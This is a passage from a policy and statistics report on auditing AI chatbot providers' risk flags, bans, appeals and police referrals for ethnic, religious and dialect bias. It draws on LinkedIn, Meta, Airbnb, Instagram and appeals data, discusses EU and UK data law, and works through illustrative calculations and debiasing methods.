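BISG also can't estimate religion, because the American census doesn't ask about it. A provider could search for surnames that are common among Muslims, but surnames can't distinguish Arab Muslims from Arab Christians, and the search would miss most converts.

### Calculating with encrypted data

LinkedIn keeps its ethnicity estimates away from the teams whose software it tests. The testing team holds the estimates, and the product team holds the software's results. Each team encrypts the LinkedIn members' identifiers in its records with its own key, and the other team then encrypts them again with its key. The order of encryption doesn't change the result, so the testers can match the records without seeing whose they are.

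The product team encrypts its results so that the testers can add and multiply them without reading them. The testers multiply each result by that member's ethnicity probabilities, add everything up and send back the totals. Only the totals are decrypted, and LinkedIn deletes the records of individual members. It also randomly changes about 5% of members' own answers beforehand, so that nobody can be sure of any one member's answer, even after repeated tests.

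Totals can still reveal data about individuals. If someone runs the calculation for a group of users and then again without one of them, the difference between the totals is that person's contribution. LinkedIn therefore sets minimum group sizes and requires approval for each new measurement. Such rules may make an audit of police referrals impossible, because a total for a small religious group might describe a single user.

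### What audits with estimated traits have found

The closest precedent for risk flags is a 2023 study of American tax audits by Elzayn and colleagues. The IRS also picks out people to investigate, but it doesn't collect race, as *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) notes. Elzayn and colleagues estimated race from names and addresses and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The lower figure counts each taxpayer fractionally, as LinkedIn does, which probably understates the gap. The higher figure comes from a method that probably overstates it. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. The selection software had no data on anyone's race, and the estimated labels were good enough to reveal the disparity.

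According to Fortune (2022), Airbnb measured how its hosts treat guests by taking a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests from 2021 and judging each guest's race from their first name and profile photo. Bookings succeeded for 94.1% of white guests, 93.4% of Latino and Asian guests and 91.4% of Black guests. This means that Black guests' requests failed about 46% more often than white guests'.

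In Airbnb's case, a guess at a guest's race was arguably a better label than the guest's own answer, because a host who discriminates is also guessing. By the end of 2024, the gap in booking success between Black and white guests had halved, and Black guests succeeded in booking almost 95% of the time, according to VRMA's *Airbnb's Quest to Tackle Racial Discrimination*, a trade group's summary of a Bloomberg report. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2025) attributes the improvement partly to changes the company had made.

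LinkedIn's published results are reassuring but not very strong. One test found no sign that software for ranking members placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members too low. Another found that software for recommending items worked about equally well for all six ethnic groups. LinkedIn counts bias as low if the groups' confidence intervals overlap, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The second test also left out members outside the United States and in states with strict privacy laws, which Osoba and colleagues suspect made the sample unrepresentative.

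LinkedIn also has a measure that compares groups' rates of wrong flags by subtracting the lowest rate from the highest. An AI provider could adopt this measure, but should divide the rates instead of subtracting them, because its flags are rare.

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes the system for delivering ads more evenly that followed the company's June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. During a campaign, the system uses BISG to estimate the ethnic make-up of an ad's audience and then adjusts who sees the ad. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the system collects surnames and ZIP codes in small batches, adds the estimates to a running count and clears the batch. An AI provider could count its flags in the same way, without storing an estimate for any user.

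In a 2024 study of ChatGPT, OpenAI used a matched-text test to look for bias without estimating anyone's ethnicity. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same requests, changing only the user's first name, and compared the replies. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of the differences between replies reflected a harmful stereotype. The study did not cover risk flags, though OpenAI could easily run the same requests through its risk classifiers.

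### Using language or dialect as the group

A provider can also compare how it flags users of different languages instead of estimating their ethnicity. It already knows which language a user writes in, so the audit requires no new data about users. The review of Meta's moderation during the 2021 fighting between Israel and Hamas compared Arabic and Hebrew content and found a serious difference in how Meta moderated the two, without estimating anyone's religion.

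The comparison is crude, though, because Arabic speakers include Christians and atheists, and most of the world's Muslims write in other languages. A classifier for French text that penalised religious phrases could treat Muslims badly without any visible gap between French and Arabic.

An audit that uses dialect needs software to detect it, and this software makes many mistakes, as Deas and colleagues found with web pages. If the provider stores the software's result on each account, it also creates something close to a record of ethnicity.

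### How wrong labels change the measured gap

Suppose a provider has 900,000 users in group A and 100,000 in group B, and its system flags 0.1% of A and 0.2% of B. The provider correctly labels 80% of the users in B but mislabels 5% of those in A as B.

| | Labelled B | Labelled A |
|---|---|---|
| Really in B | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Really in A | 45,000 | 855,000 |
| Flags on members of B | 160 | 40 |
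| Flags on members of A | 45 | 855 |
| Measured flag rate | 0.164% | 0.102% |

The measured ratio is 1.6 instead of 2 because more than a third of the users labelled B actually belong to A, which lowers B's measured rate.

The distortion is larger for smaller groups. If B made up 1% of users, labels with the same error rates would give a measured ratio of 1.14. An auditor who tolerates ratios of up to 1.25 would pass a system that flags one group twice as often as the other.

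A provider that knows how often its labels are wrong can work backwards from the measured figure of 1.6 to the true figure of 2. It can learn the error rates from users who have stated their ethnicity. But this correction assumes that the system flags mislabelled users as often as it flags other members of their real group.

The assumption fails if the label and the flag both depend on dialect. Suppose 80% of B and 5% of A write in a dialect, and the provider labels everyone who writes in it as B. Its classifier flags 0.243% of these users and 0.1% of everyone else, whatever their ethnicity. The true flag rates are then 0.214% for B and 0.107% for A, so B is again flagged twice as often. But the measured ratio is 2.4, because the label sorts users by dialect, which is also what raises the flag rate. The correction would increase the error by raising the ratio to about 3.4.

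The figure of 2.4 correctly measures how the provider treats people who write in the dialect, but it is wrong as a measure of how the provider treats an ethnic group.

Inferring religion from conversations creates the same problem. The student writing an essay on an armed Islamist group pasted a sermon into his chat. Software that guesses religion from chats might label him Muslim whether or not he is, and the risk classifier might flag him because of the same sermon. The audit would then exaggerate the gap in flag rates between Muslims and others, although it would correctly show that sermons attract flags. To detect this error, the auditor should compare the labels with users' own answers, separately for flagged and unflagged users.

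### Data protection law in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing data on ethnicity, religion, health and other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. The ban also covers estimates of these traits, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if it reveals such a trait indirectly.

One exception is explicit consent, which users must give freely. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) explain that this is difficult in hiring because applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse. They worked with InfoJobs, a job site with more than 10 million candidates, on a design in which an independent organisation asks for consent only after candidates know the outcome of their application. An AI provider that can ban its users or report them to the police faces a similar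 problem. It could also have an independent organisation ask for consent, after the provider has decided on a flag and any appeal.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) created another route, available since July 2026, by adding Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The old rule covered only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and He and colleagues point out that it applied to data for developing a system, not to monitoring it in use. Article 4a also covers providers of other AI systems and models, which should include a chatbot company whose risk classifier isn't classed as high-risk. They may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination.

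To meet the conditions, the provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must use pseudonyms and strong security, limit reuse, control and record access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed the data. Matched texts are a kind of synthetic data, so a provider would be wise to test with them first and use real users' traits only for questions that texts can't answer, such as who gets banned.

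Article 4a also bars other parties from receiving or accessing the sensitive data. LinkedIn's method fits this condition well because both teams work for the same company. Meta's survey fits less well, although its lawyers could argue that a meaningless piece of an answer isn't sensitive data. A provider that wants outsiders to hold the answers may have to rely on consent instead. Article 4a doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

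The regulation was the AI half of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The other half, which would amend the GDPR, hasn't passed. The member states agreed their position on it on 21 October 2026. That position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI models, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament has no position yet. On 7 December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

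The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 includes an exception that lets an organisation process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation to check whether it treats groups equally. The organisation may not use the data for decisions about a particular person or in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and it must stop processing a person's data if they object in writing. The exception doesn't cover political opinions, so a British audit of how flags affect people on the left and the right would need another legal basis.

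### The case against auditing by trait

The most serious objection to estimating users' traits is that safeguards work only while the people in charge enforce them. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns recorded their residents' religion for ordinary administrative reasons, and the German occupiers used those records to find Jews. A provider that links religion to suspicion of extremism would hold an even more dangerous list. Deleting the estimates after each audit helps, but a government could order the provider to run its software for estimating religion again.

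An audit that stores its estimates in a column headed "religion" makes users' religion much easier to search for than it is in millions of chats. Defenders of audits can reply that the provider already has the conversations, which reveal far more than an estimate does, but this reply is stronger when the audit keeps only counts and never creates such a column.

Another objection is that sorting people by trait is disrespectful and often wrong. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, describes demographic data as an attempt to reduce complex social concepts to categories. Religion is especially hard to categorize, since a person can leave a faith but keep its customs, or belong to a minority that other believers reject. An auditor who looks for Muslim-sounding names is also making the kind of guess the audit is supposed to catch. LinkedIn's fractional estimates avoid giving anyone a single label,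 and members can opt out, but LinkedIn still guesses about everyone who doesn't.

Critics also expect companies to find new uses for the data. After an attack, for example, a security team might ask for the religion estimates to narrow down its suspects. LinkedIn forbids its software to treat members differently because of their estimates. Meta, however, chose to have its ad system act on such estimates, in this case for a good purpose.

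Opponents of scanning may not want an audit, because a provider that wrongly flags Muslims and Christians at the same rate can advertise its surveillance as fair. But the scanning will continue whether or not anyone audits it, and without figures the people it harms will struggle to prove that anything is wrong. Some critics of Britain's Prevent programme want the government to publish data on race and religion for this reason.

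These objections are much stronger for religion than for language. Comparing flags on Arabic and English chats reveals almost nothing new about users, so a provider has little excuse for not doing it. Estimating ethnicity is defensible where good census tables exist and the provider keeps only totals. Estimating individual users' religion is hard to justify, because the labels would be poor and a leak could put people in danger. Providers can instead use matched texts to test whether a classifier reacts to religious language, and have reviewers reread flagged chats with the religion hidden. A provider that wants to know how many Muslims it wrongly bans should ask for volunteers through an organisation Muslim users trust, and accept that the answer may be imprecise.

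## Measuring what happens to flagged users

Once a provider has group labels, even approximate ones, it can track each group from the first software flag to the last appeal. The table shows one year of made-up numbers.

| | Group A | Group B | Rate in A | Rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 | | |
| Software flags | 9,000 | 2,000 | 0.1% of users | 0.2% of users |
| Flags that reviewers uphold | 900 | 200 | 10% of flags | 10% of flags |
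| Bans | 450 | 100 | 50% of upheld flags | 50% of upheld flags |
| Appeals | 90 | 10 | 20% of bans | 10% of bans |
| Successful appeals | 18 | 2 | 20% of appeals | 20% of appeals |
| Bans that stand | 432 | 98 | 48 per million users | 98 per million users |

A member of B is twice as likely to end up banned, because the software created a gap that nobody at the later stages corrected. Yet the head of the review team could truthfully report that reviewers uphold the same share of flags in both groups, and the appeals team could report equal success rates.

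### How equal rates can hide a bias

If both groups break the rules equally often, the equal rates at human review are a bad sign. Suppose 900 of the flagged users in A (10%) and 100 of those in B (5%) are real violators. A perfect reviewer would uphold only those flags. Reviewers who uphold 10% in B have wrongly upheld at least 100 flags, probably because they misread the same phrases as the software. Better reviewers would uphold a smaller share of flags in B than in A, and the two groups would then be banned at equal rates.

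The provider should therefore calculate the outcomes at each stage both as a share of the cases that reached it and as a share of all the group's users. The share of cases helps locate the problem, and the share of users shows how much harm has built up by that point. A gap between groups in any of these shares can have an innocent cause.

| Ratio | What a gap may mean | What else could cause it |
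|---|---|---|
| Flags per user | The software reacts to a proxy | Different base rates |
| Upheld flags per flag | Reviewers misread one group, or the software flags it on weaker grounds | A different mix of suspected violations |
| Bans per upheld flag | Harsher penalties for the same conduct | More serious or more frequent violations |
| Appeals per ban | One group doesn't know how to appeal or doesn't expect it to help | More of its bans are correct |
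| Successful appeals per appeal | More wrong bans in one group | Its members appeal only when they have a strong case |

Comparing only users with similar records can hide a bias, just as adjusting for prior arrests can. In its EU transparency report for 2024, OpenAI said that an automated system tracks each account's past violations, sends warnings and can lead to the account's closure. If earlier flags were biased, comparing only users with three past violations would hide that bias. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of lenders who refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods. Adjusting for the borrower's neighbourhood would hide the discrimination.

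The auditor should also count people, because counts of actions can mislead. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company sometimes takes several actions over one piece of content and counts each separately. The company also reports warnings under suspensions of service, so a group that received many warnings could appear to have received many suspensions.

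### Outcomes that nobody sees

The opening example assumed that somebody knows who the real violators are. Police who search a car learn at once whether it contains drugs. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but repayment data exist only for people who received a loan, as Gaebler and Goel (2024) note in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*.

An AI provider often can't tell whether a user it flagged was planning an attack. If it reports the user and no attack follows, the police may have prevented one, or the user may never have planned one. If it doesn't report the user, it will probably learn more only after an attack, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge account. Hardly anyone examines users the software didn't flag.

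High enforcement numbers don't fill this gap. Relman Colfax's *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, which Facebook commissioned and published in July 2020, notes that the company removed 4.7 million pieces of content linked to organised hate in three months, over 3 million more than in the previous quarter. The auditors called the figure impressive but said they couldn't judge its significance without knowing how much hateful content went undetected.

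A provider can't find out which users would have acted on a threat, so it has to ask a question people can answer, such as whether a careful reader who knows the user's dialect would see a credible threat in the conversation. It can get answers in several ways, each of which misses different things.

One check is to review users whom the software didn't flag. Random review finds almost nothing when a danger is rare, so the provider should take extra accounts from just below the threshold. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 such accounts from each of two groups, A and B, and find clear signs of suicidal intent in 5 from A and 20 from B. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. All these users had nearly the same score, so the software is probably scoring distress in B too low.

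The provider learns little from this about users with very low scores. If reviewers also read 1,000 randomly chosen accounts from the rest of group B and find no one at risk, the true share at risk could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 people in a million.

A blind second review can test whether human reviewers judge flags equally well for both groups. The provider mixes upheld and dismissed flags from groups A and B and gives them to new reviewers, hiding the first decision, the risk score and, where possible, signs of the trait. If the new reviewers reject 40 of 400 upheld flags in A and 80 of 400 in B, the original reviewers were probably less accurate, or at least less consistent, for B. OpenAI already has some of the processes needed for this. According to its 2024 report, internal experts regularly check reviewers' work, and human raters periodically check the software's output.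 The report doesn't describe these checks as blind or break the results down by group.

Two reviewers who don't know a dialect may agree because they misread it in the same way. Expert panels can catch these mistakes if they include native speakers, people who know the relevant religion, and clinicians or threat assessors. Panels are slow, so the provider could reserve them for police referrals, cases where the first two reviewers disagreed, and a small random sample of cases where they agreed.

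Panel members won't always agree on whether a flag was wrong, and the provider should publish how often they disagree. Suppose that, out of 100 upheld flags in group B, the panel unanimously rejects 20 and splits on another 30. The share of wrong flags is then somewhere between 20% and 50%, and readers couldn't see that range from a single figure.

### The hit-rate test

The hit rate, a form of precision, is the share of flags or searches that find what the searcher was looking for. The economist Gary Becker proposed using such success rates to detect discrimination. If police searches of Black drivers find drugs less often than searches of white drivers, police may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. The test is attractive to a provider because it requires no information about unflagged users.

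It can mislead when risk is spread differently within each group. In this example, 200 people in each group exceed the threshold, and the percentages are their true chances of being real cases.

| | Clearer cases | Borderline cases | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 10% | 100 people at 60% | 100 people at 12% | 36% |
| Group B, threshold 10% | 20 people at 60% | 180 people at 12% | 17% |
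| Group B, threshold 5% | 100 people at 66% | 100 people at 6% | 36% |

When the provider applies the same 10% threshold to both groups, B's hit rate is less than half of A's, only because more of B's flagged members are borderline cases. The last row shows a different group B, for which the provider uses a stricter threshold of 6% and so flags people it would not flag in A. The hit rates are now equal, so the test misses real discrimination.

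Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can give misleading results in practice. They developed an alternative that estimates each group's spread of risk and threshold together. Gaebler and Goel object that its results depend heavily on the exact statistical model and that the data alone can't determine them.

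Gaebler and Goel suggest combining the hit rate with the decision rate. Applied to risk flags, their test indicates a lower threshold for group B only if the provider flags B more often and those flags are correct less often. This result is guaranteed to be right if B's share of the people at each level of risk only rises or only falls as risk rises.

The proof starts by assuming that B's threshold is at least as high as A's. Under the condition, one group is riskier than the other, both overall and among people above any given threshold. If B is less risky, the provider would flag it no more often than A. If B is riskier, its flags would be correct at least as often as A's. So if B is flagged more often and has a lower hit rate, its threshold must be lower than A's.

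The paper found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, reoffending and police searches. It also applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

The condition is more doubtful for chatbots. It can fail when decision makers judge one group's risk better than the other's, which is likely if a classifier handles a dialect badly. In the earlier example of users who joke about killing someone, a single threshold flagged ten times as many people in B, with a tenth of the hit rate. The combined test would wrongly indicate that B had a lower threshold, though the provider would still have found a real problem by using it.

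The provider must also decide what counts as a hit. In the opening table, both groups had a 10% hit rate when judged by the provider's own reviewers, so verdicts from blind second reviewers or a panel are safer.

### Instagram's account rules

In mid-2019, researchers at Facebook (now Meta) tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts over bullying and other violations. NBC News reported the results in July 2020, citing current and former employees. American users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts under the proposed rules than those whose activity suggested they were white, according to El Infonet's repost of the report, *Facebook ignored racial bias research, employees say*.

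The employees said managers told them to stop studying racial bias in the system and not to share the findings with colleagues, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*. Instagram then introduced a slightly different version of the rules without testing it for racial bias. Alex Schultz, a Facebook vice president, denied that the company had ignored research. Facebook also replied that the study's method was flawed, according to Business Insider's *Black Instagram users were 50% more likely than white users* (2020).

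That criticism has some basis. Facebook didn't record users' race. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, Facebook used a measure called "multicultural affinity", based on the content people interacted with. If that content also triggered the rules, the measured gap could be larger than the real gap between Black and white users. The published figure also doesn't show how many of the disabled accounts had broken the rules. These are reasons to improve the study, for instance by having reviewers who didn't know the group labels reread a sample from each group, but they don't justify launching revised rules without testing them.

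The civil rights audit, published in the same month, found that Facebook had a tool called Fairness Flow, which checks whether a model is equally accurate for different groups. During India's 2019 elections, Facebook used it on a model that picked out political content for human review, because underestimating the risk in one language would have left too few reviewers for that language. However, teams could choose whether to use the tool, and some had no access to it. The auditors wanted regular testing to be mandatory for every team that builds such models. They said they couldn't judge how well Facebook's efforts worked, partly because they lacked full access to the details.

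Outside auditors may not know what to ask for. According to a *Washington Post* report reposted by IBW21, a Black advocacy organisation, Facebook's outside auditors later said the company hadn't told them the details of its internal research on how its algorithms affected minorities. MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* reported in November 2021 that Meta was looking into whether its platforms treat users differently by race. What the company found about account removals remains unclear.

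### What users report

Researchers without access to a platform's logs can survey its users. For *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked 909 American adults whether a social media site had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

| | Lost an account | Comparison group | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
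|---|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 16% | White, 10% | 2.5 (1.5 to 4.2) |
| Transgender participants | 19% | Cisgender, 10% | 4.0 (2.1 to 7.6) |
| Conservative participants | 21% | Moderate, 10% | 2.9 (1.5 to 5.9) |

The odds ratios adjust for differences in age, education, income and other traits. For removals of single posts, the difference between Black and white participants was smaller and not statistically significant. This could be because small gaps per post add up to larger gaps per account, but the survey can't confirm that.

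A second survey asked 207 people from these three groups what the sites had removed. Some 20% of conservatives described clearly false content, compared with 3% of Black participants. Some 11% of Black participants described posts about racism or racial justice, compared with 1% of conservatives. Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost content that broke the rules, while Black and transgender users often lost content that followed them or fell into a grey area.

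The researchers relied on participants' own descriptions because they couldn't check the deleted posts. They also disclosed that all of them were politically liberal and none was Black. Readers who distrust the classification can still accept the main point for a provider, that similar gaps in account removals can have very different causes and somebody has to read the cases to tell them apart.

### What appeals can show

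Appeals are among the few data on wrong bans that a provider already collects. Anthropic first published figures in *Platform Security* (2025), then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and in updates in January and July 2026.

| Period | Bans | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 5.1 | about 3% |
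| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 3.5 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic may have started banning people less accurately, or it may have become more generous on appeal. It may also have banned more people for reasons that are easy to get wrong, such as their location. Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by breaking the appeal totals down by violation and by the system that triggered the ban. Relman Colfax recommended that Facebook analyse its appeals by violation type.

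Comparing appeal success rates between companies is even less informative. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. In *DSA Appeals*, Maynard calculates a rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, with wide differences between platforms. These are mostly content decisions by social media companies and online services, so these rates don't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate.

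Outcomes also vary with who hears the appeal. EU users can take disputes with platforms to independent bodies. According to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, one of these bodies, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases, while another, Appeals Centre Europe, sided with the user in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. The two bodies may have received different kinds of cases or applied different standards.

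Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes over the kinds of content relevant to risk flags. When the Centre could see the posts, it disagreed with 22 of 36 removals under rules on dangerous organisations, 12 of 20 under rules on violence and crime, and 10 of 18 under rules on suicide and self-harm. It also disagreed with platforms in 138 of 183 cases where they had left up content reported for violence or crime. People rarely dispute decisions they think are right, so these aren't error rates for all decisions, but they do show that platforms mistakenly remove some content and mistakenly leave some up.

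Account suspensions are much harder to check. The centre received over 5,000 eligible disputes about them in a year but could decide fewer than 150 by reviewing the content. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. In most of the other disputes, the platform didn't supply the post that led to the suspension, sometimes saying it couldn't find it. An AI provider that wants its bans to be checkable needs to keep the flagged conversation, the rule it applied and the record of each decision for as long as an appeal is possible.

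Appeal data also leave out users who don't appeal. In the opening table, both groups win 20% of their appeals, but the provider reverses 4% of all bans in A and only 2% in B, because members of B appeal half as often. They may write English less confidently or fear drawing attention to themselves. Practical obstacles can also prevent appeals. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) found that Instagram's appeal buttons didn't always work.

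The provider can estimate how many unappealed bans were wrong by taking a random sample from each group and reviewing it the way it reviews appeals. If reviewers would reverse 5% of the sampled bans in group A and 15% in group B, unappealed bans are wrong about three times as often in group B, even though appeals from both groups succeed at the same rate.

### What 200 police referrals can reveal

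Mistaken police referrals do the most serious harm, but referrals are too rare to compare groups precisely. OpenAI made just over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose a religious group makes up 10% of users and the company refers its members at the same rate as everyone else. On average, 20 of 200 referrals would concern the group. The standard deviation is the square root of 200 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 4.2, so the number would fall between 12 and 28 in roughly 95% of quarters, and only a share above 14% would suggest that the company refers the group's members at a higher rate.

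Now suppose that OpenAI refers members of the group 1.5 times as often as others. They would then account for about 14.3% of referrals, which is barely above the cut-off, so a single quarter would reveal the gap only about half the time. Pooling more cases helps:

| Cases | Expected from the group | Range by chance | Chance of detecting a rate 1.5 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 referrals (one quarter) | 20 | 12 to 28 | 50% |
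| 400 referrals (half a year) | 40 | 29 to 51 | 79% |
| 800 referrals (one year) | 80 | 64 to 96 | 97% |
| 20,000 software flags | 2,000 | 1,917 to 2,083 | nearly 100% |

Disparities take longer to detect in smaller groups. A group that makes up 2% of users would average four referrals a quarter if referrals were proportional, and anything from one to eight would be unremarkable. The count would have to reach nine, more than twice the group's share, to stand out as high.

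The calculation assumes that the referrals are independent, but five people discussing the same plot could produce five referrals at once. If OpenAI refers users mostly in a few countries, the auditor should use the group's share of users in those countries as the baseline, instead of its share worldwide. If a provider changes its referral test halfway through the year, pooling the year's referrals mixes two policies, and a bias that began with the new test will look smaller than it is.

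A provider can avoid the wait by auditing an earlier stage, the software's flags. With 20,000 flags, an audit could detect that the group is overrepresented even at a share of just 10.4%. The provider could then fix the software before the bias affects many referrals. But this audit can't detect bias among the investigators who decide which cases go to the police.

For that decision, the provider can have a panel of people read all 200 referrals, along with 200 escalated cases that investigators chose not to refer. The panel wouldn't know which cases had been referred or, as far as possible, which group each user belonged to. If the panel found that 6 of the 20 referrals from the group didn't meet the company's own test, the provider would have six cases to correct, whether or not the difference between groups was statistically significant.

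## Correcting a biased flag

Once a provider knows why its system wrongly flags one group more often, it can choose a correction that fits the cause. Retraining the classifier won't help if human reviewers created the gap. If an automatic rule locks users out before anyone reads their chats, training the reviewers won't help those users.

| Cause of the gap | Correction to try first | Main risk |
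|---|---|---|
| The system looks for a belief or a topic | Look for threats and preparation instead | It has to read more of each conversation |
| Annotators misread a dialect | New labels from people who know it, then retraining | Speakers of the dialect may disagree |
| The training data have few harmless uses of a phrase | Add harmless examples | The system may ignore real threats that use the phrase |
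| A feature such as location acts as a proxy | Remove it and related features | Other features may carry the same information |
| Scores run too high in one language | Change the threshold for that language | More missed cases in that language |
| Reviewers uphold weak flags in one group | Reviewers who know the group's language and customs | They may trust the software too much |
| A wrong flag does too much damage | A milder response | Real cases get the milder response too |

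### What four options cost

The illustrative figures below show the effects of four options in the main example, where the system wrongly flags members of group B twice as often as members of group A, and 10 of the 100 true cases are in B. They assume that a threshold strict enough to halve a group's false positive rate also lowers detection there from 90% to 80%.

| Option | False flags in A | False flags in B | All false flags | True cases missed |
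|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 9,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 | 10 |
| Stricter threshold for everyone | 4,500 | 1,000 | 5,500 | 20 |
| Stricter threshold for B alone | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 |
| Dialect error removed, same detection | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

A stricter threshold for everyone spares the largest number of harmless users, but it doubles the number of missed cases and doesn't make the system fairer, because members of B are still twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

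A stricter threshold for B alone spares 1,000 harmless people for each extra missed case, compared with 500 for the same change in A. This means the flags removed in B are only half as likely to be correct as those removed in A, so the system's scores overstate the risk in B. People who want one standard of risk for everyone could therefore support a higher threshold for B.

However, the system would then miss 20% of the true cases in B and 10% of those in A. The provider would also have to know or guess the group of every user it scores, not just of those in an audit sample. Using different thresholds for ethnic or religious groups may also be illegal.

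Removing the dialect error is the best of the four options if it works, because the provider spends money on labelling but doesn't miss more cases. If three people who know the dialect each relabel 5,000 messages at one minute per message, the labelling takes 250 hours. However, no published method has removed the whole error without losing some detection.

### When changing the threshold helps

Moving a threshold makes sense when a system ranks messages well but its scores run too high for one language. Sabadin and colleagues tested an open toxicity classifier on harmless sentences resembling hate speech. Its typical score was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag a typical harmless sentence in Portuguese but not in French.

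A separate threshold for Portuguese would reduce false flags in that language, but it wouldn't make this classifier good. In all 11 languages, it was little better than chance at ranking veiled hate above harmless sentences that looked similar. A provider should check this ranking before changing the threshold, because if the system can't tell the two kinds of message apart, a new threshold only exchanges false flags for missed hate.

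British police have tried a stricter threshold for everyone. They use software to search for faces in a national database. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that an independent test commissioned by the Home Office had found the software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold.

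The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, according to DESIblitz, which cites *The Guardian*. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order lasted only until the following month.

The forces had a real concern, but the drop in leads doesn't show how many correct matches they lost. If most of the missing leads were wrong, the police lost little. A provider that tightens a threshold should have reviewers read a sample of the flags this removes, to estimate how many real cases it now misses.

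### Better labels and automated debiasing

Relabelling is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to remove bias automatically. An early attempt, *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2020), found that simple techniques could reduce the gap between dialects, but that their success depended heavily on how the training data was built.

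In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several automated methods with relabelling, using about 86,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. One method trains the main classifier alongside a small model that predicts toxicity from dialect alone, so that the main classifier relies less on dialect. The researchers then discard the small model. Another keeps only the third of the tweets that are hardest for a classifier, on the theory that classifiers learn shortcuts from easy tweets.

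The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, rewrite tweets labelled toxic from African American English into standard English. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

| Method | Harmless dialect tweets wrongly flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
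| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training against dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelled data | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race. Keeping the hardest third gave promising results on dialect, but it barely narrowed the gap between Black and white authors, from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Relabelling reduced the gap to 3.7 points. A provider that tested only on dialect could have launched the filtered version believing it had solved the problem.

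Automated debiasing could also reduce accuracy. Training the classifier to rely less on swear words lowered the share of harmless tweets with swearing that it wrongly flagged from 65% to 44%, but its overall accuracy fell from 94% to 90%.

The researchers agreed with only 84% of the relabelling changes in a sample of 50. They warned against using GPT-3's translations in a real system and recommended recruiting speakers of the dialect or experts on it. The test labels came from the same crowdworkers as the training labels, so the percentages in the first column are only approximate.

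Still, relabelling reduced the wrong flags on dialect tweets by only a quarter. A similar reduction would cut group B's false flags from 2,000 to about 1,500. The provider's total would then be 10,500, compared with 10,000 in the best row of the cost table.

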